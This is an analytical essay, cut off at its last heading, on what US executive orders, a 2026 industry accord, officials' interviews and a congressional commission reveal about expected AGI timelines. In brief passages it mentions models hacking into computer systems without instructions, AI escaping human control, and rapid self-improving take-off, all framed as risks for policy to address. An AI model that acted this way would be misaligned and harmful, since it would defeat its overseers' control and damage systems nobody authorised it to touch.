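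Most of the order concerns protecting computer systems. Its full text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 2 July to prioritise defending military and civilian federal networks. By the same date, the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The Department of Homeland Security was to help defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

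The part that bears on timing is about models that companies have not yet released. By 1 August, several departments were to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, would decide how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could

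- ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can get the model early.

A developer may offer up to thirty days, or none. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or approval for new models.

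The order contains very little about how AI will advance. Trump wrote that advanced AI "capabilities make our Nation stronger" but raise new national security considerations, and that his administration would keep working with industry "as these capabilities evolve". He didn't write how far or how fast they would evolve.

But the instructions do imply an expectation, and a firmer one than those in the Action Plan. An official who thought dangerous hacking by AI was five years away would have had little reason to make the NSA define a threshold for it within 60 days. In July 2025 the White House had written that such risks might come "in the near future", and eleven months later it was building a procedure for particular models. The order is good evidence because it is specific, but that also means it reveals little about expectations of AGI. A model could break into banks better than any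 human hacker and still be unable to run a small business. Biden's memorandum had also covered biological and chemical weapons and self-improving AI, so if anything Trump was responding to a narrower and more immediate worry.

I don't think the lack of a licensing power shows that the White House expected nothing it would need to stop. Trump opposed compulsory rules for AI on principle, so he would probably have left out a licensing power anyway.

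### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order, as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, but agencies do not have to change older regulations, contracts or presidential documents.

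The order's title sounds as if superintelligence has arrived, or nearly. In the opening section, Trump says that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and that they "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". As they improve, he says, "they increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

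These statements are not a forecast in the sense used here, because they give no date, no probability, and no level of capability that a future system could be measured against. Because of the word "increasingly," the new era could begin at any time. The only prediction is that AI will continue to improve, which almost nobody in 2026 denied. Trump also didn't claim that current systems match people across nearly all tasks. He treated them as tools, writing that they "amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans do things they couldn't do before.

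For now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines that as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so even a spam filter probably qualifies. Trump had used the same definition in his AI order of January 2025.

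The White House also applied the new name, superintelligence (SI), to earlier policies. According to the fact sheet, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* quoted at length in Russian, Trump reversed Biden's harmful measures on SI, and the 2025 Action Plan set out more than 90 federal measures to win the SI race. In 2025, people did not generally regard Biden's measures as regulation of superintelligence.

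A better explanation for the new name is public relations. According to the Hindustan Times, the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A president facing that opposition could want a new name whether he expected AGI in 2028, in 2060 or never, so I put the ratio in the test for signals at about 1. It might be a little below 1, because officials who took the technical idea of superintelligence seriously and expected to need a word for it soon would have had a reason to object to using the word for something else.

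### What the new name does to official language

Before the order, an official who told Congress that superintelligence was ten years away would have been making a forecast that others could check. The government now uses "Super Intelligence" for software it already owns. Under that usage, "The United States will have Super Intelligence by 2030" would be true because the country already had such software in 2020. A promise to "win the SI race" could mean selling chatbots abroad or building a machine that outthinks every scientist. The official term differs from "superintelligence" only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound alike in a speech or hearing.

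The order doesn't name "artificial general intelligence", so officials can still use the term, but someone who has just had to remove "AI" from a department's website may hesitate to put "AGI" in a report. Officials could instead describe a future threshold without a label, such as "systems that do the work of a research team without supervision". This would be an improvement, because the existing labels have always had several definitions. But it takes more effort, and the people who draft government documents tend to reuse approved terms.

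The new usage also makes evidence harder to find. A search of federal documents for references to superintelligence would return few from the years before October 2026. After that, it will return grant notices and procurement rules about ordinary software.

A new legal definition could restore a threshold. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one for Congress. According to Sky TG24's *AI in USA si chiamerà Super Intelligenza* (2026), the proposal must reflect the capabilities described in the order's first section and assess whether the new definition should change, widen or replace the existing one. A definition that covered only systems able to "do much more than imitate" human intelligence would exclude the junk-mail filter, but its drafters would have to decide which systems qualify.

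But the White House also wanted the definition to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reported. A definition tied to the frontier would move whenever the best models improved, much like NSM-25's "frontier AI model". Some system would always meet it, so it could not be used to predict when AI would arrive at a given level. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that only Congress can change the legal definition. It adds that the order does not specify whether Kratsios's proposal will be public, so he could meet the deadline without outsiders learning what he proposed.

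In the meantime, agencies began to comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for AI, said in a notice that it was updating its communications "to incorporate the term 'super intelligence' as directed", according to a summary of the order on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary. Trump went further than his order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", as Arnold & Porter reported, although he did not mention a penalty. Most publications have kept writing "AI", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In his remarks about the name, Trump has not given a date for any development in AI.

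### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the renaming, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it is voluntary. Arnold & Porter describe four layers of oversight that a company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, and that stop it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
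2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer marks a change since the Action Plan. That plan, published by the White House in July 2025, mentioned the "alignment" of AI models only in connection with whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points. The risks it covered were mostly that people would misuse or steal AI, or that systems would be too unpredictable for military use. Fourteen months later, Trump signed a document that treats models breaking into computers without instructions as something companies must prevent. Concern about what a model does by itself is more closely connected with expectations of very capable AI,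 but officials could have one without the other, because a mediocre system with internet access can also do damage that nobody asked for.

The Accord's four layers are for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", whatever those models can do, so they don't depend on a future threshold either. The signatories added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". People confident that superintelligence would arrive in two years would probably have wanted binding rules sooner. But the six companies and the President had other reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement, and this wording would have been easy for both sides to accept.

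Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force the following Sunday, 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton's task includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, which also says that Trump calls Clayton his "AI czar".

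If any intelligence agency has estimated when foreign or American AI will reach a given level, Clayton is well placed to know about it. But Trump may have chosen him simply because Trump regards AI as a security problem, and the appointment doesn't show whether Clayton has read such an estimate.

"SI-enabled threats" could mean anything from a telephone scam with a cloned voice to an AI system that escapes human control. The Justice Department has given the best indication of how the administration understands the phrase. It set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in the National Law Review, quotes passages in which the department aims to prevent misuse of SI by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force will coordinate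 investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and deal with Clayton's Force. It also takes over the work of an Artificial Intelligence Task Force that the Attorney General had announced in January. Prosecutors can bring all of these cases against people who use the AI of 2026. The department's list does not include a model that breaks the law without human direction, the problem that Trump and the six companies had put in the first layer of their Accord two weeks earlier.

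## What officials have said about dates

Neither Biden nor Trump put a date for AGI in a directive, but a few people who worked for them have discussed dates in interviews and posts. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, came closest to making a forecast, in an interview with the columnist Ezra Klein after leaving office. The New York Times published the interview on 4 March 2025 as "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

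### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan told Klein that something like AGI was quite likely during Trump's presidency, though he didn't love the term. AGI is usually defined as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". Buchanan wasn't sure AI would quite meet that definition within four years, but he expected it to come close. He had watched models improve from inside the government, and he thought people could reasonably conclude from the trend that this was coming pretty soon.

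Unlike most officials' remarks, Buchanan's prediction that "something like AGI" is "quite likely" during Trump's term can turn out wrong, because the term ends on 20 January 2029. The prediction is still loose, since "quite likely" could mean 60 percent or 85 percent, and "something like AGI" would let Buchanan claim success with a system that critics thought fell well short.

Klein went further than Buchanan, his guest. He said that the most transformative technology in perhaps all of human history would arrive in a "two- to three-year time frame", which from March 2025 means by early 2028. Buchanan called for some intellectual humility in reply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed this as doubt about the timing, but he later added a correction, reporting in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* that Klein had emailed him to suggest that Buchanan was mostly uncertain about what to do,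 and less so about when AI would arrive. Klein is probably right, because Buchanan went on to say that one could expect the technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a slightly different version, writing that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. This wording allows about another year and refers to a different capability. Readers could therefore infer 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030 from one interview.

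Buchanan also said that the Biden team had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office, and that "the next team" would have to deal with it. One example was the AI Safety Institute, which he said was meant to prepare whoever came next, "whether it was us or someone else". If his account is accurate, senior people in the Biden White House expected the important developments to come during the presidential term that began in January 2025.

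Buchanan's account fits what his colleagues did at the time, though officials who have just lost power have a motive to call unfinished work a foundation. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, named 2027 and 2030 among the years to prepare for. Two years earlier, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan had assembled an interagency planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might go, with outcomes that ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. The exercise doesn't show that anyone expected AGI soon, since governments often rehearse events they think unlikely, but it makes it hard to argue that Biden's staff invented the concern after they left.

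### Sullivan before and after he left office

On 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest national security threat the incoming administration would face. He said China or Russia would be the easy answers, but chose "the scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

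A few days later Sullivan gave a telephone interview to the news site Axios. Its column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarised his warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. The column also describes a technology that "many believe will be smarter and more capable than humans", but that wording is the column's own, and Sullivan may not be among the "many". He gave no date for AGI. The next few years could be decisive because AGI was about to arrive, or because countries were about to choose whose chips and software to depend on for decades.

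The same column reports that in background conversations with its writers, senior Biden officials always came back to China and were unusually blunt that every move was meant to keep it from winning. It's a little surprising that they emphasized China in private and not an approaching AGI. Officials who expected AGI within four years would worry about China winning, but so would officials who expected only better drones and hacking.

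Sullivan was more precise in the summer, when he was teaching at Harvard. Nathan Labenz asked him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution how soon he expected powerful AI and how powerful he expected it to be. Sullivan called the arrival of transformative AI in the next couple of years a "distinct possibility" on which a government has to base policy. He did not think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about how many obstacles remained.

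He sounds less confident than Buchanan, but the two statements don't contradict each other. Someone who puts the chance at 65 percent can truthfully call AGI both "quite likely" and not inevitable. Still, they had worked in the same White House with access to much the same information, and Buchanan described AGI as likely while the other official spoke of it as a contingency to plan for. So Buchanan's view was not necessarily that of the Biden administration, let alone of "the government" in the headline.

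Sullivan had also read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and create superintelligence within a few years. He shared it widely and phoned technologists to ask how realistic it was. Some called it totally credible and others less so. He admitted that he thinks in linear, concrete terms and struggles with ideas such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. That difficulty is relevant to his AGI forecasts, since self-improvement is one of the main reasons people give for very early dates.

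### Sacks, Krishnan and Vance

In March 2025, Marcus supposed that David Sacks, Trump's new adviser on AI, shared his friend Elon Musk's belief that AGI was close. Whether or not Sacks ever held that belief, by August he was arguing against people who did.

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), rejects the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. Sacks saw the opposite happening, with the best models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics. He did not deny that the models were improving strongly.

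Sacks claimed only that no company was pulling far ahead of the others, though commentators have often treated this as a denial that AGI is near. AGI could still come from five companies improving their models at about the same rate. Take-off is supposed to begin once AI can do most of the work of AI research. Until then, companies would overtake one another whether or not a take-off was coming, so the close competition of 2025 showed that none had begun but was little evidence about 2028. Sacks seems to have known this. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he called the current situation "Goldilocks" but added that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change".

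Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, made the stronger claim, writing on X that month that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The main evidence offered for this conclusion was GPT-5, which had disappointed many people who expected a larger improvement. But one product can't prove much about the next ten years, and GPT-5 was roughly in line with the previous trend.

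Krishnan did not say what period he meant by "imminent", so nobody can judge whether he was right. If he meant that AGI would not arrive within about a year, events have supported him. If he meant five or ten years, nothing that happened in August 2025 could have settled the question. The following month he described the race with China in terms that would let a country win it without anyone building AGI. He told an audience that the race was about the whole range of AI products, from chips to applications, and about getting most of the world to use American ones, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

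Vice President JD Vance discussed AI with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in Rome in May 2025. Six days before that interview appeared, Douthat (2025) published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Vance had read Kokotajlo's scenario. In *AI #117*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, Zvi cited Vance as a reason to write essays, since someone like the Vice President might read them.

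Vance had read the forecast, but he did not adopt its date or offer one of his own. When the conversation turned to whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he worried that China would not pause too. Some people who fear such a scenario were disappointed by his answer, while others were pleased that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable. The answer suggests he gave some weight to the possibility of losing control of AI, but it would make as much sense if he expected such AI in 2045 as in 2027.

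Musk is the one Trump appointee whose predicted date has passed. The AI Now Institute cites his April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025, which was wrong by most definitions. He made it as a private citizen, before joining the administration for a few months starting in January 2025.

None of these men is known to have changed his forecast in 2026. In January, Sacks still said that pessimism was endangering the American lead (Fortune, 2026). But he and Krishnan had left their jobs by the time Trump proclaimed a "new era of Super Intelligence" that September. Fortune was calling Sacks the former AI czar by early June, and Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of that month. Krishnan gave no reason, according to The Jerusalem Post, so his departure is poor evidence that the White House had come to disagree with him.

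| Speaker | Office held at the time | Date | Capability named | Date forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | None (joined the administration in January 2025) | April 2024 | AI smarter than any human | Around the end of 2025 | AI Now Institute |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | January 2025 | AI that could lead to catastrophe | None; the "next few years" are decisive | Axios |
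| Ben Buchanan | None (Biden's AI adviser until January 2025) | March 2025 | Something like AGI | Quite likely by 20 January 2029 | Interview with Klein |
| JD Vance | Vice President | May 2025 | AI that gets out of control | None | Interview with Douthat |
| Jake Sullivan | None (professor at Harvard) | Summer 2025 | Transformative, powerful AI | Possible within a couple of years; not certain by 2030 | The Cognitive Revolution |
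| David Sacks | Special adviser for AI and crypto | August 2025 | Rapid take-off to superintelligence | None; says that predictions of it were wrong | Marginal Revolution |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser on AI | August 2025 | AGI | None; not "imminent" | His post on X |

The two people in the table who named a year or term for the arrival of AGI-like systems held no office at the time. Unlike former officials, a serving official who names a year has to defend it in later interviews and budget hearings. The former officials' candid estimates are useful, but they don't commit the government to anything.

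### How Buchanan's window compares with outside forecasts

Nobody can score Buchanan's forecast until January 2029, but it can be compared with outside forecasts from 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) that spring for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This implies that experts see roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so they presumably put the chance by January 2029 far lower than Buchanan did. The institute has also said that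 recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has separate questions for an easier and a harder definition of general AI. The easier one, "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a fairly easy test of imitating a person in conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school-leaver's mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The harder one adds a long conversation with expert judges, difficult questions in many academic subjects, programming problems and the assembly of a complicated model car. In late July 2026, forecasters expected a system to meet the easier definition in August 2028 and the harder one in October 2032. Buchanan's deadline falls between the two dates.

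The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, follows a trend much like the one that Buchanan had in mind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), thought that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR put it at 16 hours or more for a model that it evaluated in March 2026. From then until Trump leaves office there is time for about eight more doublings:

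16 hours × 2^(34/4.5) ≈ 3,000 hours, and 16 hours × 2^(34/4) ≈ 5,800 hours

These tasks would take a skilled person one and a half to three years, at 2,000 working hours a year. An AI that could do them would closely resemble what Buchanan described. But METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, its tasks are mostly in software, and a model that fails half the time is a poor substitute for an employee. Buchanan's argument holds if the trend doesn't slow much before January 2029 and if ability at long software tasks carries over to other work.

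Buchanan's estimate was close to the current crowd forecast under the easier Metaculus definition, but decades earlier than the forecast under the institute's definition. This gap may come more from differing definitions than from differing beliefs about the technology.

### The technical objection

Marcus gave AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving within two to three years of March 2025. He listed four abilities that an AGI would need and that existing models lacked:

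- applying an abstract rule to new cases, however different they are from the training data;
- reasoning reliably over abstractions;
- keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up;
- understanding complex sentence structure and meaning.

Marcus had published the same list in a book in 2001, and he thought nobody had found a principled solution to any of the problems since. To illustrate the first, he pointed out that OpenAI's o1-mini model, despite immense amounts of training data, often failed to multiply 20-digit numbers, which any good calculator can do. Although a person would also use a calculator for this, Marcus was using arithmetic to test whether a model had learned a rule or only many examples of it. He thought all four problems might be solved at once, but compared this to a cartoon in which a miracle fills the gap in a proof. He thought it much more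 likely that some would take longer than three years.

This argument is good if the four problems are separate. If each had an even chance of being solved by 2028, independently of the others, the chance of solving all four would be 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. But if they are symptoms of one weakness, a single advance might fix them all, and the chance would stay near 50 percent. A model could also meet Buchanan's standard of "almost any cognitive task" without a principled solution to any of the problems, by writing programs and checking its own answers, even if it understood arithmetic no better than before.

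The evidence Marcus relied on in early 2025, o1-mini and the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is also out of date. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The AI Now Institute had warned in 2025 that FrontierMath covers only a narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions. A high score does not show that a model could run a department. Marcus still disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI.

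Later in 2025 he put AGI 8 to 15 years away, or roughly 2033 to 2040, which differs from Buchanan's estimate by perhaps ten years. That is sooner than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it, and the whole range would have looked early compared with the Obama White House's estimate of "at least decades".

Suppose Buchanan gave AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2029 and Marcus gave it 3 percent (both figures are invented). If it arrives by then, the odds that Buchanan had the better picture should rise by a factor of about 23 (0.70/0.03). If it doesn't, the odds that Marcus did should rise by a factor of about 3 (0.97/0.30), so a miss would be weaker evidence against Buchanan than an arrival would be for him.

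### Whose interests the dates serve

The AI Now Institute distrusts the early dates because they come from companies that build large models, and the claim that AGI is very close is central to what these companies tell investors. In the institute's view, the claim keeps money flowing into data centres, makes today's defects look temporary and gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing systems. The institute thinks the government became the "chief enabler" of these companies under both Biden and Trump.

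It contrasts their claims with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent a billion dollars on AI and got little for it.

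Officials depend on companies for much of what they know about unreleased models. But Sullivan said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had also consulted academics, investors and technologists who were sceptical of AI, and his refusal to treat any date as certain suggests he listened to them. The survey is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers were judging whether present methods would be enough to reach AGI. Many people who expect AGI soon also think it will take a few new ideas and that somebody will find them.

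Commercial interests can also favour later dates. Fear of imminent AGI leads to calls for regulation and for limits on chip sales, which cost AI and chip companies money. Sacks and Krishnan were both technology investors before they joined the government, both opposed heavy regulation, and Sacks favoured selling more American chips abroad. Their dismissal of the fear was therefore convenient for much of the industry. For Buchanan, an early date makes the chip controls he had worked on look better. None of this shows that the three men were insincere, but an observer should give their remarks less weight than the same remarks from someone with nothing to gain.

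### Belief without a plan

Lee raises his objection in the title of his Understanding AI article, which begins by saying that lots of people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, "But what does that mean?" Klein had pressed Buchanan on the same point, asking why nobody has much to propose beyond voluntary testing and chip controls if this is among the most important technologies in history.

Buchanan said that officials should understand what a measure will do before taking it. He called the chip controls unusual because they were a good idea however the technology turned out, and would allow time for other measures. Sullivan said on the podcast that officials should work on the risks they can already describe, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, because doing so would prepare them for the stranger ones.

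These are fair answers to the charge of inconsistency, since officials can be confident about a problem without having a solution. But they don't settle Lee's question, which was still open after the Biden administration ended. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how the Vice President's ideas on AI might turn into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force. If governments with very different expectations all lack a plan, the lack of one is weak evidence of what any of them expects.

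A harsher version appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about superintelligence, in the thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, which discussed Klein's interview. One commenter argued that the government "hasn't a clue". The commenter reasoned that AI companies openly say they will upend the existing balance of power, so a government that believed them would rush to nationalise or ban their work. Because the government had done neither, the commenter concluded that it couldn't have grasped what it claimed to know. The commenter was very sceptical that AGI was near, but thought that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action.

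Another commenter replied that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know or not know anything so complicated. Buchanan could not have nationalised OpenAI, whatever he believed. A president would have needed money and probably a new law from Congress, and the courts would have had to allow the seizure. According to Buchanan, the Biden team also expected the critical period to come after January 2025, so emergency measures in 2024 would have looked premature even to someone convinced that transformative AI was coming.

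Drastic action could also do harm. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers what a deadline three years away might be used to justify: nationalising laboratories, keeping foreign researchers out, banning certain large models. Any of these could stifle the innovation and collaboration needed to make AI safe. Write p for the chance that AGI comes soon, B for the good that nationalisation does if it comes, and C for the damage if it doesn't. Nationalising is worthwhile only if

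p × B > (1 − p) × C

To justify the seizure, B has to be more than about 0.4 times C if p is 70 percent, and more than nine times C if p is 10 percent. The LessWrong commenter evidently thinks B is enormous, because the alternative might be human extinction. An official who doubts that the Energy Department would build AGI more safely than OpenAI could put B near zero or below, and then no value of p would justify the seizure.

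Inaction is therefore evidence that the officials were insincere only to the extent that they thought drastic measures would work. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he took the existential questions seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than the immediate ones. An official who felt that way could believe Buchanan's date and still do roughly what the Biden administration did.

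## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Biden's staff had avoided such drastic action. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs in about three years. The comparison suggests that the commissioners thought AGI was very important and also fairly close, but their recommendation gave no date.

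### A body that can only advise

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it debated China's entry into the World Trade Organization, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Party leaders in both chambers appoint the 12 members, who hold hearings, publish research and send Congress a report every November. In the letter that opens USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the commissioners quote their mandate to report on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship" with China.

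Congress doesn't have to act on any of the commission's recommendations. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) called the annual report a roadmap for lawmakers, and a Reuters story republished by ThePrint described the commission's proposals as hawkish. Like NSCAI's members, the commissioners don't have to budget for what they recommend. Because the commission's subject is China, they will tend to present any important technology as a contest with China, whether or not they expect it to mature soon.

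Commission members also approve a long report as a whole. All 12 voted for the 2025 edition. A member who thought AGI was 40 years away could have accepted the 2024 report rather than fight over one of its 32 recommendations, although this one was hard to overlook because it was listed first.

### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is far higher than the first, which a system could meet by equalling an ordinary adult at everything. A system that met the second would be close to superintelligence. The second standard is also harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for which the median expert's year was 2050. Anyone who takes the commissioners' definition literally would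 therefore have to expect their AGI after 2050 or disagree with the experts by a wide margin.

The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. They didn't say how much money this should involve. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and a company will hesitate to build a data centre for a customer whose funding may end after a year.

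The commission also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", MeriTalk reported. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can require companies to fill its orders before other customers' orders. Most military orders have the lower rating, DO, and suppliers must put DX orders ahead of those too. A chipmaker with a DX order for an AGI programme would have to delay commercial orders, and if necessary orders for other weapons programmes, to deliver on time.

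The length of federal multiyear contracts is a poor guide to when the commission expected transformative AI. These contracts generally run for up to five years, so the first would have ended around 2030 if Congress had acted on the recommendation in 2025. But agencies can award new contracts when old ones run out, and five years is a normal period for buying computing capacity of any kind.

The DX rating is better evidence. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 would have had little reason to delay submarine parts in 2025, but someone who thought it might be five years away could have considered the delay worthwhile. The recommendation therefore suggests that at least some commissioners took early arrival seriously, though not that they thought it was likely. Someone who gave AGI a 15 percent chance by 2030 and thought losing the race would be a disaster might have made the same proposal as someone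 who gave it an 80 percent chance, particularly as neither would have had to justify the delay to the Navy.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. Critics immediately objected that the commission had offered very little evidence of such a race.

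The 2024 report describes the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That description covers critical and emerging technologies in general, so it would still be true if China were ahead in batteries and behind in language models. Even a close second place in language models would not show that the Chinese government wanted AGI, since good models are useful for many other things.

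The Chinese government's stated targets for AI, however, are economic. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It contrasts Washington's talk of a "race to AGI" with a less abstract discussion in Beijing about how AI can help manufacturing, health care, farming and robotics. Kyle Chan told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

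China could be racing for AGI in secret, but such a race would probably show in how it allocates its advanced AI chips. American export controls have made these chips scarce there, so a government racing for AGI would presumably concentrate them in one or two of its best laboratories. RAND instead describes an inefficient allocation of chips among companies, an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, and local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen setting up their own AI laboratories and pilot zones. This looks like ordinary Chinese industrial policy, which is often wasteful. It would be consistent with a small secret project, but not with one on the scale that the commissioners proposed for the United States.

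Helberg's claim is easier to defend if "China" includes Chinese companies. DeepSeek, whose models surprised American investors in January 2025, says it is trying to build AGI. But American companies say the same, and few people would take this as evidence of a US government AGI programme, which the commissioners were proposing because none existed.

The commission's own later research fits Chan's description better than Helberg's. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper published in March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but it is mainly about China's open models and factories. It describes China releasing open models that need less computing power to use, and Chinese factories using them and producing industrial data that nobody else has. China could therefore gain an advantage even if American chip controls succeeded in limiting the training of its largest models.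 According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission found in its 2026 annual report that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export restrictions. Neither the military's demand for chips nor the use of AI in factories implies that China has a view about when AI will surpass human thinking.

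If no such race exists, the recommendation loses much of its justification, but it is still evidence of what people in Washington believed about AGI. Helberg may have been sincere about AGI even if he was wrong about Beijing. But he gave no date for its arrival, and a race wouldn't imply that it was near, because two countries can race towards something that neither will reach for 30 years.

### The argument for going first

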